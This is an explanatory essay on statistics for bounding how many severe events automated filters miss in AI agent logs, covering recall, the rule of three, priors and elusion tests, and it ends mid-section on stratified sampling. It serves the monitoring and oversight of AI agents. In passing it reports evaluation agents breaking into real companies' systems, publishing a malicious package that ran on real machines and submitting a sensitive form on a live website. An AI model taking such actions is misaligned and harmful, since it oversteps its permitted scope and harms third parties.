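# How many severe events are missed when large logs are filtered before human review

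## What does it mean to miss an event in a filtered log?

AI agents are language models that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies that build or deploy them keep logs of what they do. After an accident, or as a precaution, the companies search these logs for signs of serious harm, such as a break-in to someone else's computer system or a deleted database. The largest logs have hundreds of millions of entries, so reviewers first apply automatic filters that discard nearly everything, and people read only the rest. Some of the harm may be in the discarded entries, where nobody will see it. Estimating how much harm those entries could contain is a statistical problem that predates AI. Lawyers face it when they search a company's e-mail for evidence, and so do doctors when they screen a population for a rare disease.

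A *record* is one unit of the log that a filter keeps or drops, usually the transcript of one conversation or one run (an agent's single attempt at a task). A *severe event* is one that meets a stated definition of serious harm and that the review is meant to find. A *filter* is any automatic step that passes on some records (the *flagged set*) and drops the rest (the *discarded set*).

### The filtering chain

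No one can read a very large log in full. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) reports that legal document review averaged 20 to 25 documents an hour over three years of experiments. In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched 481 million transcripts. At 20 an hour, a typical pace for lawyers, reading them all would take one person about 24 million hours, or 12,000 working years. Agent transcripts can also be far longer than legal documents. The runs behind four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours.

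Legal review ran into this limit first. Oard and Webber describe how firms initially had junior lawyers read every document, so the cost rose with the size of the collection. Firms then filtered by keyword search, and people read only the documents that matched. The aims were to cut the collection to a manageable size and still catch the great majority of the relevant material. Oard and Webber qualify the second aim with "it is hoped", and most of the difficulty of the subject lies in meeting it.

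A review of AI logs also usually starts with a text search, because matching text takes very little compute per record. Reviewers who worry that agents reached the internet might search for public IP addresses and web addresses, as Anthropic did, and keep every record with a match for further review. Because the search ignores context, it flags harmless runs in which an agent only quoted a web address from its instructions, and it misses any harmful run whose record contains none of the search terms.

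Next, a classifier or a language model reads what the search flagged. There is still too much for people to read at this point. Anthropic's text scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which would take about 230 working years at the lawyers' pace. The model works from a rubric, which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* as a decision procedure in ordinary language for judging whether a behaviour is present in a log. They advise evaluators to refine the rubric by reading example transcripts, then check the model's labels against human judgements, where possible on transcripts that were not used to refine it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives similar advice. In its *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, reviewers read a few transcripts by hand, build a "scanner" that turns some part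 of each transcript into a result, and compare a subset of the results with known correct answers.

Finally, people read what remains and decide which cases are real. They can reject many false alarms at this stage. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. They argue that such cases will be rare, so checking each alarm by hand is easy, and the evaluator should concentrate on a procedure that minimises false negatives, the real cases that it fails to flag. That priority seems right, but it leaves open how an evaluator would learn the number of false negatives, since by definition nobody has looked at them.

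The chain can miss a severe event at any step. Suppose a log contains 10 severe events, the text search flags 8 of them, the model passes on 7 of those 8, and the human readers recognise 6 of those 7. The *end-to-end recall*, the share of all severe events in the log that the whole chain finds, is 60%. It equals the product of the shares that survive each step (8/10 × 7/8 × 6/7). It can never exceed the share that the text search flags, because no later step can recover a record that the search missed.

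### Recall and the figures that resemble it

In a hypothetical log of 1,000,000 records, 10 records contain one severe event each. A filter flags 10,000 records, including 8 of those 10.

| | Severe event | No severe event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9,992 | 10,000 |
| Discarded | 2 | 989,998 | 990,000 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

*Recall* is the share of severe events that the filter flags (8 of 10, or 80%). *Precision* is the share of flagged records that contain a severe event (8 of 10,000, or 0.08%). *Prevalence* is the share of all records that contain one (10 in a million, or 0.001%). The *elusion rate*, a term from legal review, is the share of discarded records that contain one (2 of 990,000, or about 0.0002%).

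Recall is the share of severe events that the filter caught. Reviewers who read only the flagged records can calculate precision but not recall, prevalence or the elusion rate, which all depend on what the discarded records contain. They may therefore be tempted to replace recall with another figure or with accuracy, the share of all records that the filter sorts correctly. The following example applies four filters to the same invented log.

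| Filter | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Elusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0% | undefined | 99.9990% | 0.0010% |
| Flags 2 records, both with events | 20% | 100% | 99.9992% | 0.0008% |
| Flags 10,000 records, 8 with events | 80% | 0.08% | 99.0006% | 0.0002% |
| Flags 100,000 records, 10 with events | 100% | 0.01% | 90.0010% | 0% |

Neither accuracy nor precision is a good guide to how many severe events a filter misses. Accuracy is almost entirely a count of the harmless records that the filter left alone, so ten severe events in a million records barely affect it. A filter that flags nothing scores 99.999%, while the filter that finds every event has the lowest accuracy of the four. Precision reflects how many flagged records reviewers must read for each event found (1,250 for the original filter). Reviewers can raise precision to 100% by flagging only the most blatant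 cases.

The elusion rate is more misleading because it does describe the discarded records, but with events this rare it is always tiny. It ranges only from zero for the perfect filter to 0.001% for the useless one. To interpret it, a reviewer has to multiply it by the number of discarded records and compare the result with the number of events found. In a different log where the filter also found 8 events and discarded 990,000 records, an elusion rate of 0.01% would mean 99 missed events and a recall between 7 and 8%.

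Kirgis and colleagues recommend that people check a balanced subset of the labels, with cases from each class. This works for common behaviours, but the same rarity makes it unreliable for severe events. In the invented log, a random sample of 100 discarded records would include one of the 2 missed events about once in 5,000 attempts. The checkers would nearly always find no misses, and recall computed directly from their subset would be 100%.

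### From events found to events present

A simple identity connects what a review found with what was there:

events found = recall × events present

In the invented log, 8 = 0.8 × 10. Reviewers who see 8 events can apparently work out the total by dividing 8 by 0.8. They get 10 and conclude that 2 events are missing.

Real reviewers do not know the recall their filter achieved on this log, because to compute it they would need to know that the log contains 10 events. They may have a recall measured elsewhere, typically on *test positives*, which are records known to contain a severe event, either real or made for the purpose. That figure describes the filter's average performance. If the filter flags each event with probability 0.8, independently of the others, a log with 10 events yields exactly 8 finds only about 30% of the time. It yields 9 finds in 27% of cases and 7 in 20%. A log with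 8 or 12 events could also easily yield 8 finds. Dividing the number of finds by this average recall therefore gives a central *estimate* of the number of events, which may be too high or too low. People who want assurance about missed events care mainly about the cases where it is too low.

When a review finds no severe events, the estimate is uninformative. Dividing zero by the share of severe events the filter catches gives zero, whether that share is 80% or 8%.

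Reviewers who want a limit on the number of missed events need an *upper confidence bound*. They can find it by calculating how likely the filter is to flag 8 or fewer events for different numbers of events in the log. With a recall of 80%, this happens about 10% of the time if the log contains 13 events and about 4% of the time if it contains 14. If the reviewers reject any number for which the probability is 5% or less, they rule out 14 or more. Their upper bound is then 13 events present and 5 missed, more than twice the estimate of 2 missed.

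An upper bound at 95% confidence is a limit computed by a method that, over repeated use, falls below the true value at most 5% of the time. For example, if many logs each contained 14 events, reviewers following the rule just described would report a bound below 14 only when they found 8 events or fewer, which would happen in about 4% of the logs. Saying that this log has a 95% probability of containing no more than 13 events is a different claim, which requires a further assumption about how common such events were before anybody looked. The upper bound of five missed events is the most that the data reasonably allow, and two is still the better estimate.

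The bound also assumes that recall is exactly 80% and that the filter catches or misses each event independently. If the true recall for the kind of event in this log is 60%, the plain estimate is already 13, and a proper bound is well above that.

### Missed events, the underlying rate and future risk

Reports of a log review can conflate three quantities that need separate bounds. One is the number of *events missed in this log*, a fixed whole number that someone could in principle find by reading every discarded record. In the invented log, it is 2.

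The *underlying rate* per record is a property of the process that produced the log, in which certain models worked on certain tasks with certain permissions. If the same process ran again, it might produce 6 events or 14. So even if reviewers read all one million records and found all 10 events, they could only conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 17 per million, assuming the events are independent.

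The *chance of an event in future use* depends on the rate, the number of future records, and whether conditions stay the same. At 10 events per million records, another 100,000 records under unchanged conditions have a 63% chance of containing at least one. If conditions change, there is little support for this calculation. All four incidents that Anthropic disclosed occurred in cybersecurity evaluations built by a single outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left the agents connected to the internet and the models ran without the cyber safeguards included in the released versions. Anthropic may well be right in believing that the behaviour is unlikely to arise in ordinary use, but a count of events in evaluation logs cannot establish this.

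*Coverage*, the share of all relevant activity that is in the searched log, also limits all three. Even a filter with perfect recall does not improve coverage. One of Anthropic's four incidents was found only in August 2026, in transcripts that an earlier search had left out.

### What counts as one event

Reviewers have to define an event before they can calculate how many were missed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 runs. Those incidents comprised six runs, because four runs of one evaluation attacked the same company. The rate is therefore about one in 47,000 runs if reviewers count incidents, or one in 23,500 if they count the runs involved. Counts of harmful actions or affected machines would bear no fixed relation to the number of runs. In one incident, a single run published a malicious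 software package that then executed on 15 real systems, and in another, an agent scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one.

Recall also depends on whether we count runs or incidents. If a filter flags one of the four runs against the same company and the single run behind each of the other two incidents, it has found 3 of 6 runs, a recall of 50%, but all 3 incidents, a recall of 100%. A company that wants to notify every victim needs the recall by incident, since one flagged run is enough to start an investigation. Estimating how often a model behaves this way requires counting runs.

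However, four runs of the same evaluation against the same target resemble one another, so a filter that misses one will probably miss the rest. Calculating bounds as if they were four independent trials overstates how much evidence they provide. Incidents are closer to independent, but there are fewer of them, and a single incident may span several records, for example when an agent hands part of its work to subagents that have their own logs. A filter that judges records one at a time may then miss the incident because no single record looks severe.

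The number of missed severe events also depends on how "severe" is defined. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four further kinds of behaviour, including exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company considers these significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins and reports minimal real-world impact. Running commands on the server would arguably count as severe if the definition were "unauthorised access to a third party's system", but not if it required substantial damage. Reviewers cannot apply a recall figure measured under one definition to the other, because a filter built to catch break-ins might flag 80% of those and hardly any of the wrongly submitted forms.

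## If no event was found, how many could there still be?

When a review finds no severe events, the simple estimate of how many occurred is zero, however poor the filter. Only an upper bound can distinguish a thorough search from a careless one. The simplest bound comes from medicine and assumes that observers notice every event. Log reviews need a version that allows for missed events, and the right version depends on whether reviewers want to bound the number of events in one log or the underlying rate.

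### The rule of three

Suppose a doctor gives a new drug to n patients and none of them has a serious reaction. If each patient independently has a probability p of reacting, the chance of seeing no reactions at all is (1 − p)^n. With a true risk of 1%, a group of 100 patients would escape entirely about 37% of the time, so 100 clean cases hardly count against a 1% risk. The 95% bound is the risk at which this chance falls to 5%:

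(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean cases, the bound is 1%.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in a medical journal article titled "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Louis had treated the same problem in a statistics journal two years earlier. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, revisit one of the 1983 examples. An established contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue visible on a scan, causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule gives a bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. If the new agent were as dangerous as the old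 one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave the same warning to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

The 3 in the rule depends on the confidence level because it is the negative natural logarithm of the error probability the reviewers accept.

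| Confidence that the rate is below the bound | Bound |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.3/n |
| 95% | 3.0/n |
| 97.5% | 3.7/n |
| 99% | 4.6/n |

Published figures can differ because some use a two-sided interval and others use only an upper bound. Bland's *Detecting a single event* gives 350 as the number of event-free cases reviewers need to be fairly sure that a rate is below 1%, whereas GOV.SI's *Statisticna tabela*, an official Slovenian table for animal disease surveys, gives 299. Bland uses a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% in the upper tail and gives an upper limit of 3.7/n. A bound on missed harm needs only the upper side, so 3/n is the right figure.

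The rule approximates an exact result, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The two differ noticeably only in small samples. For 10 cases the exact bound is 26% and the rule gives 30%, for 30 cases they are 9.5% and 10%, and for 1,000 cases both are 0.3%. The exact result is the *Clopper-Pearson* bound for zero events. After x events in n trials, that bound is the rate at which the probability of seeing x events or fewer is exactly 5%. The usual textbook interval, built from a standard error, fails here because the estimated standard error is zero when there are no events. According to Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, no other popular frequentist method leads to 3/n.

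The 3/n limit applies to the average rate, and the count in any particular batch can exceed its average. Tuyl and colleagues also correct a common misuse of this limit, which is to conclude that if n records contained no events, the next n will contain at most three. Suppose the first batch has no events and the second, of the same size, has four. If conditions did not change, each event was equally likely to fall in either batch, so the probability that all four fell in the second is 1/16, or 6.25%. With five events, it is 3.1%. At the 95% level, four events are therefore compatible with a first batch that had none, but five are not. Tuyl and colleagues accordingly suggest a "Rule of Four" for future counts.

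### Imperfect recall

Let r be the end-to-end recall, and assume for now that the reviewers know it exactly.

A record leads to a find only if it contains an event and the chain catches that event, which happens with probability rp. Substituting rp for p in the derivation above gives a bound on the underlying rate:

p ≈ 3/(rn)

A recall of 50% doubles the bound, and a recall of 20% makes it five times as large. Vets make the same adjustment when they test a herd for disease. *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, from the US Department of Agriculture's animal health service (APHIS), gives an example in which the test detects 86% of infected animals. Detecting a disease that infects 10% of a large herd then takes a sample of 33 animals, close to the 35 that the simple formula gives. The 86% corresponds to end-to-end recall because APHIS defines it as the sensitivity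 of the entire testing process, including errors in collecting, shipping and interpreting the specimens.

The number of events actually present in a log needs a different calculation. If the log contains M severe events and the chain catches each independently with probability r, it misses all of them with probability

(1 − r)^M

Reviewers who found no events can rule out every M for which this probability is 5% or less. At a recall of 50%, the chance of missing all of four events is 6.25% and the chance of missing all of five is 3.1%, so the bound is four. The following table gives both bounds for a log of one million records in which the review found no events.

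| Recall | Most events in this log | Highest underlying rate, per million records |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 4 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 13 | 15 |
| 5% | 58 | 60 |

If recall is perfect and no event was found, the log contains none, but the process that produced it could still have a rate of three per million and have produced none by chance. At low recall the two columns nearly agree, because most of the uncertainty then comes from the filter. To claim with 95% confidence that a log contains no severe events, reviewers need a recall of at least 95%.

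The size of the log does not appear in (1 − r)^M because only records that contain an event can produce a find. Another million harmless records would leave the bound unchanged. In an APHIS example, detecting the presence of 10 infected animals takes a sample of 59 in a herd of 200 and a sample of 300 in a herd of 1,000, about 30% of the herd in both cases. Each infected animal has roughly a 26% chance of being both sampled and recognised, so the chance of missing all 10 is 0.74^10, or about 5%.

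It is therefore a mistake to use the size of the whole log as n in 3/n. For a million records with no finds, the calculation gives three per million, and a company might report that the log contains at most three severe events. If the filter's recall is 20%, the log could contain 13. The n in the rule of three counts only cases in which an observer would have noticed an event, so records that a keyword search passes over do not count. A filter that flags nothing would also find no events in a million records, and the formula would give the same bound even though the filter provides no evidence.

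The 3/n rule applies to the discarded records when readers find no events in a random sample of them, with n as the sample size. The number of flagged records they read can't serve as n. If readers found no events in 10,000 flagged records, 3/10,000 would apply to the kind of records this filter flags, which are a poor guide to the ones it dropped.

Ecologists who count birds and bats killed by wind turbines have dealt with this problem for years. In *Evidence of Absence (v2.0) Software User Guide*, Dalthorp, Huso and Dail (2017) explain that searchers may overlook a carcass, a scavenger may take it first, or it may lie outside the searched area or the monitored period. To estimate the overall probability of detection, researchers place carcasses at known spots, measure how often searchers find them and how long they last, and combine these figures with the share of the site and season that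 the searches covered. In *Estimating wind-turbine-caused bird and bat fatality when zero carcasses are observed*, Huso, Dalthorp and Dail (2015) point out that a count of zero can mean either few deaths, or many deaths and a poor search, and that telling these apart is critical for a rare species.

### When the review found a few events

The earlier bound of 13 events, for 8 finds at a recall of 80%, came from a binomial sum. For k finds and M events present, the sum is:

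P(k or fewer finds) = Σ C(M, i) × r^i × (1 − r)^(M − i), for i from 0 to k

Here C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the M events the chain finds. The bound is the largest M for which the sum exceeds 5%. When k = 0, the sum is (1 − r)^M.

Suppose a review finds four events at a recall of 90%. If the log contained six, the review would find four or fewer unless it caught five or all six:

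1 − 6 × 0.9^5 × 0.1 − 0.9^6 = 0.114

For seven events, the corresponding figure is 0.026. The reviewers can rule out seven but not six, so they may have missed up to two. At a recall of 50%, every combination of hits and misses is equally likely, and the sum reduces to counting combinations:

M = 15: (1 + 15 + 105 + 455 + 1,365) / 2^15 = 0.059

M = 16: (1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820) / 2^16 = 0.038

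The log may contain as many as 15 events, in which case the review missed 11 of them. The next table gives the largest number of missed events consistent with the data at 95% confidence.

| Recall | 0 found | 1 found | 2 found | 4 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 50% | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| 20% | 13 | 20 | 27 | 39 |

Finding more events raises the bound on the number missed. These calculations hold recall fixed, so additional finds are evidence that the log contained more events in total.

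Finding events changes only the numerator of the bound on the underlying rate. The bound rises from 3/(rn) with no finds to about 4.7/(rn) after one, 6.3/(rn) after two and 9.2/(rn) after four. The first find raises it by little more than half, although the plain estimate goes from zero to a positive number. In *First time seeing a rare event*, Cook uses a Bayesian method and gets almost the same upper bound, with an interval from about 0.1/n to 4.7/n after one event in n trials.

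*A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* (Green, 2025) uses the same binomial model for the number of infected animals that a test detects. It then replaces the fixed sensitivity with a range of plausible values, because researchers who treat sensitivity as exactly known may choose samples that are too small. Uncertainty about a filter's recall likewise loosens every bound in this section.

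### Records that share a cause

All these formulas assume that the trials are independent. Runs in AI logs often are not, because many use the same environment (the simulated computer system or website in which an agent works).

Suppose evaluators run an agent 1,000 times, detect events perfectly and see none. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the event rate. But suppose they did 50 runs in each of 20 environments, and a run ends in a break-in exactly when its environment has a misconfigured network. After one run in an environment, the other 49 add no information, so the evaluators have only 20 independent observations. The exact bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 14%. Even if one environment in ten were misconfigured, there is a 12% chance that a random choice of 20 would include none of them and all 1,000 runs would be clean.

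Real logs usually lie between these extremes. Survey statisticians often divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of records in each group and ρ is the correlation between records in the same group. With 50 runs per environment and a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 runs count as about 170 independent runs, and the bound is about 1.8%. This formula is only a rough guide for very rare events. Evaluators can't estimate ρ from a log with no events, but they can assume a value from earlier logs or report the bound for both extremes.

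The filter's misses can also share a cause, which is the more serious problem for the count of events. The bound of four events at 50% recall holds only if the filter has an independent chance to catch each one. Suppose instead that all the events in a log are of one kind, like the four runs against the same company that Anthropic reported, and that the filter recognises either all events of that kind or none. The probability of finding nothing is then 50% whether the log contains one event or a thousand. At 90% recall, the probability is still 10% for any number of events. That is above the 5% threshold, so the reviewers cannot give any upper bound at 95% confidence. Counting incidents instead of runs does not help when several incidents involve the same unfamiliar technique.

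The formulas also assume that every record has the same probability of containing an event, but violating this assumption matters less. If records are independent but some are riskier than others, a log with no events is slightly less likely than the formula implies for the same average rate, so 3/n remains a valid bound on the average. However, the rate among a risky minority of records can be much higher than the average. Suppose 900,000 of a million records are ordinary conversations and 100,000 are runs of agents with internet access. With perfect recall and no events found, the bound is 3 per million for the whole log but 30 per million for the agent runs alone. A company that plans to deploy more agents needs the second figure.

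### What different priors give

The bounds so far use only the data from the search. A Bayesian analysis also uses a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believed about the rate before the search. Combining the prior with the data gives a *posterior*, which supports statements that the earlier bounds do not, such as a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%.

Analysts often use a beta prior for a rate. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior carries about as much information as *a* events in *a* + *b* earlier trials. If *n* new trials produce no event, the posterior is Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*), with mean *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Winkler and colleagues use the 167 patients without a reaction to show how much the posterior depends on *a* and *b*. The table combines their results for the last prior with direct calculations for the others.

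| Prior | Mean of the posterior | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.59% | 1.8% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.30% | 1.1% |
| Beta(0, 0) | 0% | 0% |
| Informative, Beta(0.042, 27.96) | 0.022% | 0.11% |

Statisticians call the first three priors "noninformative", meaning that the data should determine the result, with little influence from the prior. They give similar answers when there is a moderate number of events, but with no events their answers range from the rule of three to complete certainty that the drug is harmless. Winkler and colleagues conclude that an analysis with such a prior cannot be called objective. They add that these priors are unrealistic because they place half of the probability on risks above 50%, which no radiologist would believe of a contrast agent.

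They recommend an informative prior. Theirs has a mean equal to the old agent's risk of 0.15% and a 5% chance that the new agent is more than five times as dangerous. With this prior, the upper limit falls to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule of three's. They also varied the strength of the prior from the equivalent of 1 patient to 5,000, and the limit never exceeded 0.4%.

This argument for using what is known is sound, but the example also shows how a prior can add assumptions its author didn't intend. Both stated beliefs sound modest, and the prior carries only as much weight as data from 28 patients, but a beta distribution with a = 0.042 puts much of its probability very close to zero. Before any patient has received the new agent, the prior implies roughly even odds that the risk is below one in several hundred million, which few doctors who expected the new agent to resemble the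 old one would accept.

Tuyl and colleagues respond differently to the conflict among noninformative priors. They show that only two of the common choices, the uniform prior and one due to Zellner, agree with the rule of three, which they count in favour of the uniform prior. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) proposes a less demanding way to use expert opinion, in which the expert only has to say whether certain "borderline" priors are plausible.

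The dispute matters less for the number of events in a log when recall is high. Suppose reviewers start with a prior that makes every number of events equally likely. If they find none, the 95% limits are 1, 4 and 13 for recalls of 90%, 50% and 20%, the same as before. More optimistic reviewers might start by considering each number 20% less likely than the number before it, and so expect four events on average.

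| Recall | Limit with the even prior | Limit with the optimistic prior |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 3 |
| 20% | 13 | 6 |
| 5% | 58 | 10 |

At a recall of 90% the prior makes no difference, but at 5% the optimistic limit mostly reflects what the reviewers believed before they searched. Huso and colleagues found the same pattern for wind turbines, where the prior clearly influenced their limit when the detection probability was below about 0.15 and had minimal influence above about 0.45.

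### Is the 95% bound too pessimistic?

In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson argue that the rule of three serves decision-makers badly because it only describes a worst case. They propose an estimate of 2/(5n) when n observations contain no events, and the ordinary proportion otherwise. The formula approximates an earlier method by Quigley and Revie that minimises the largest expected error. In one of their examples, about 1% of sepsis deaths nationally were avoidable, and a hospital that had changed its procedures then saw no preventable deaths among 50 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6%, which cannot show an improvement. Their estimate is 0.8%, which they conclude suggests a reduced risk.

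That conclusion goes further than the data allow. If the risk had stayed at 1%, a group of 50 patients would have no preventable deaths 61% of the time. The proposed estimate falls below 1% whenever a hospital has more than 40 patients and no preventable deaths, so it would often suggest an improvement where nothing had changed. As a single best guess, 2/(5n) is more useful than zero, but it can't assure readers that the true rate is that low. A rate of exactly 2/(5n) would produce no events about two-thirds of the time, and much higher rates often would too.

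Quigley and colleagues make a stronger point, that adding the bounds from separate logs overstates how many events could have been missed. Suppose a company searches ten logs at a recall of 50% and finds nothing. Each log has a bound of four missed events, and adding these gives 40, but the total could only be that high if all ten logs were close to their worst case. If the misses are independent, the company can pool the logs before calculating the bound, which is then four for all ten together. Similarly, multiplying a pessimistic recall for each step in a chain of filters gives an end-to-end recall that is too low.

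Winkler and colleagues object that a cautious input can make the final answer less cautious. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. To find the chance that she was ill, her father needed the test's false-positive rate, which the programme had so far observed to be zero. A true rate of zero would have meant she was certainly ill. With the rule of three's upper bound of 3/13,000, the chance was just under 2%. An informative prior gave a false-positive rate of 1/14,000 and a chance of 5.3%. The conservative bound therefore made the illness look about a third as likely as the prior did, so a parent relying on it could take the risk too lightly. Similarly, if a classifier has never raised a false alarm, a log reviewer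 who uses the upper bound on its false-alarm rate could dismiss its first alarm too easily.

Someone who has to weigh costs should work with the whole posterior, or with its mean. If a search with 50% recall finds nothing, the even prior gives a mean of one missed event, compared with an upper bound of four. A company deciding how much to spend on a second search should use the mean, because the bound would exaggerate the expected benefit.

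A published assurance is different, because its readers may not share its writers' prior. A developer may believe that its models almost never break into other systems, and with a recall of 5% that belief would largely determine the result of a Bayesian analysis. But outsiders want the log review to check that belief. The wind-turbine software also has to serve people on both sides of a permit, and its 2017 version uses a standard prior by default and lets users enter their own only through the command line. For a developer that reviews its own logs, the bound without an informative prior is the better headline figure. The developer can still publish the Bayesian result next to it, provided that it states the prior and shows how the limit changes under a less favourable one.

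## What does a random sample of the discarded records prove?

The bounds so far depend on the filter's recall, which reviewers often do not know. Reviewers can also read a random sample of the discarded records. Lawyers call this an *elusion test*. In US litigation, each side must hand over the documents that answer the other side's requests (the *responsive* documents), and the test estimates how many of them a search missed. According to Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, one court ruled that an elusion test was a reasonable and proportionate way to find out what an agreed list of keywords had missed.

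If readers find x events in a random sample of n records from a discarded set of N, the estimated number missed is

N × x / n

In a patent dispute over neck-worn fans, one party read 2,397 documents from a discarded set that apparently held 590,706 and found two responsive ones, according to the ruling on FindLaw. At that rate, the full set would contain about 490 responsive documents. Two finds are weak evidence for that estimate, and the 95% upper bound is about 1,550.

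### The exact bound

If a random sample of n records from a discarded set of N contains no events, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3N/n missed events. This bound works well when the sample is a small part of the discarded set, but it is too high when the sample is a large part, because the rule assumes an unlimited number of records. If reviewers have read half of the set and found no events, for example, any missed events must be in the other half.

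The exact calculation uses the *hypergeometric* distribution, which describes draws without replacement from a finite set. If M discarded records contain an event, the sample misses all of them with probability

C(N − M, n) / C(N, n)

This equals a product of M factors, one for each event that has to fall outside the sample. For a sample of 500 from 1,000 records and four events, it is

500/1,000 × 499/999 × 498/998 × 497/997 = 0.062

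A fifth event lowers the probability to 0.031, so a clean sample rules out five events but not four. The next table compares the two bounds for 1,000 discarded records.

| Records read, all clean | Rule of three | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 28 |
| 500 | 6 | 4 |
| 900 | 3 | 1 |
| 950 | 3 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0 |

The difference matters mostly late in a filtering chain, where a model may have rejected only a few thousand records and people can read a good share of them. If the sample does contain events, the bound is again the largest M for which the probability of finding x or fewer exceeds 5%. That probability is now

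Σ C(M, i) × C(N − M, n − i) / C(N, n), for i from 0 to x

When M is small compared with N, the probability that the sample misses all M events is close to (1 − n/N)^M. This is the earlier formula for the probability that a filter finds nothing, with n/N in place of recall. The sample is in effect a second filter. If the readers recognise every event they see, reviewers know its recall exactly because they chose it.

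The elusion test's hypergeometric bound holds even if all the events are of one kind that the filter cannot recognise, because its probabilities come from the random draw and not from the behaviour of the filter or the agents. But the reviewers have to draw individual records rather than all the runs from a few environments.

### A case where the test works

*TensorBound* (Li, Sha and Chen, 2026) studied bugs in the software that translates AI models into operations on a chip. The researchers looked for cases where the software loses the correct link between a value and the memory or operation that belongs to it. Their 7,509 records were public bug reports and security notices, not agent logs, but they filtered them much as a log reviewer would. Two language-model reviews judged every record separately, and a third settled disagreements. The models kept 780 records and excluded 6,729. After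 several more rounds of review, people confirmed 264 of the 780.

The researchers then drew 600 of the exclusions at random, about 9% of them, and found four bugs that the models should have passed on. The estimate is 6,729 × 4/600, or about 45 missed bugs, with an exact 95% interval of 14 to 111. The recall of the first filter follows from the number of confirmed bugs:

264 / (264 + 45) = 85%

Replacing 45 with 14 gives a recall of 95%, and replacing it with 111 gives 70%. Someone who only needs an upper limit on the number of missed bugs can use the one-sided bound of 99, which gives a recall of at least 73%.

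The test was informative because missed bugs were common enough for a sample of 600 to find a few. About one exclusion in 150 was a mistake. But the estimate of recall varied widely between the three batches of 200 that the researchers drew, which contained zero, three and one missed bugs. If they had stopped after the first batch, they would have estimated recall at 100%. The second batch alone would have given 72% and the third 89%.

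Li and colleagues fixed the definition and the models' decisions before they drew the sample. Two people judged each record independently, without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed on 592 of the 600. However, the models had excluded every record in the sample, so a judge who knew the design could guess the verdicts anyway. The public release also omits the individual judgements, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but not the four finds it is based on. Finally, the calculation treats the 264 as exact, although later rounds may have wrongly removed some bugs.

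The study's formal criterion was 95% confidence that at least 95% of the exclusions were correct. This was much weaker than the actual result, because the sample could have contained as many as 21 missed bugs and still met it. If 5% of the exclusions had been wrong, about 336 bugs would have been missed and recall would have been 44%.

The result is less precise when reviewers lack a good count of what they found. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues give an example with 500,000 documents. An initial sample suggests that 2% of them, or 10,000, are responsive. A sample of 1,500 discarded documents contains 10 responsive ones, from which they estimate a recall of 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. This interval is too narrow because it treats the 10,000 as known, when that number is also estimated from a sample.

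### A case where the test fails

Anthropic's text scan kept 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts and discarded the other 472 million or so. Suppose reviewers had read a random sample of the discarded transcripts and found no severe events.

| Records read, all clean | Most events among the 472 million |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 470,000 |
| 100,000 | 14,000 |
| 1 million | 1,400 |
| 10 million | 139 |
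| 113 million | 10 |
| 449 million | 0 |

A sample of 3,000 is larger than the one in the fan case and five times as large as the one in *TensorBound*, but here it could not rule out 470,000 missed severe events. To rule out more than 10, people would have to read 113 million transcripts, which would take about 2,800 working years at the lawyers' pace. To rule out even one at 95% confidence, they would have to read 95% of the set.

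The 3,000 readings would still show that the filter is not discarding a harmful behaviour that occurs in one of every few hundred transcripts. Reviewers could also have a language model read many more records than people can. But the model may miss events too, so the bound would again depend on recall, which someone would have to measure for the model.

### Sampling by classifier score

A simple random sample spends most of the readers' time on records that are almost certainly harmless. If a classifier has given every discarded record a score, reviewers can divide the records into *strata* by score and read a larger share of the suspicious ones. To correct for the unequal shares, they estimate the event rate in each stratum and weight it by the stratum's size:

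p = Σ (N_h / N) × p_h

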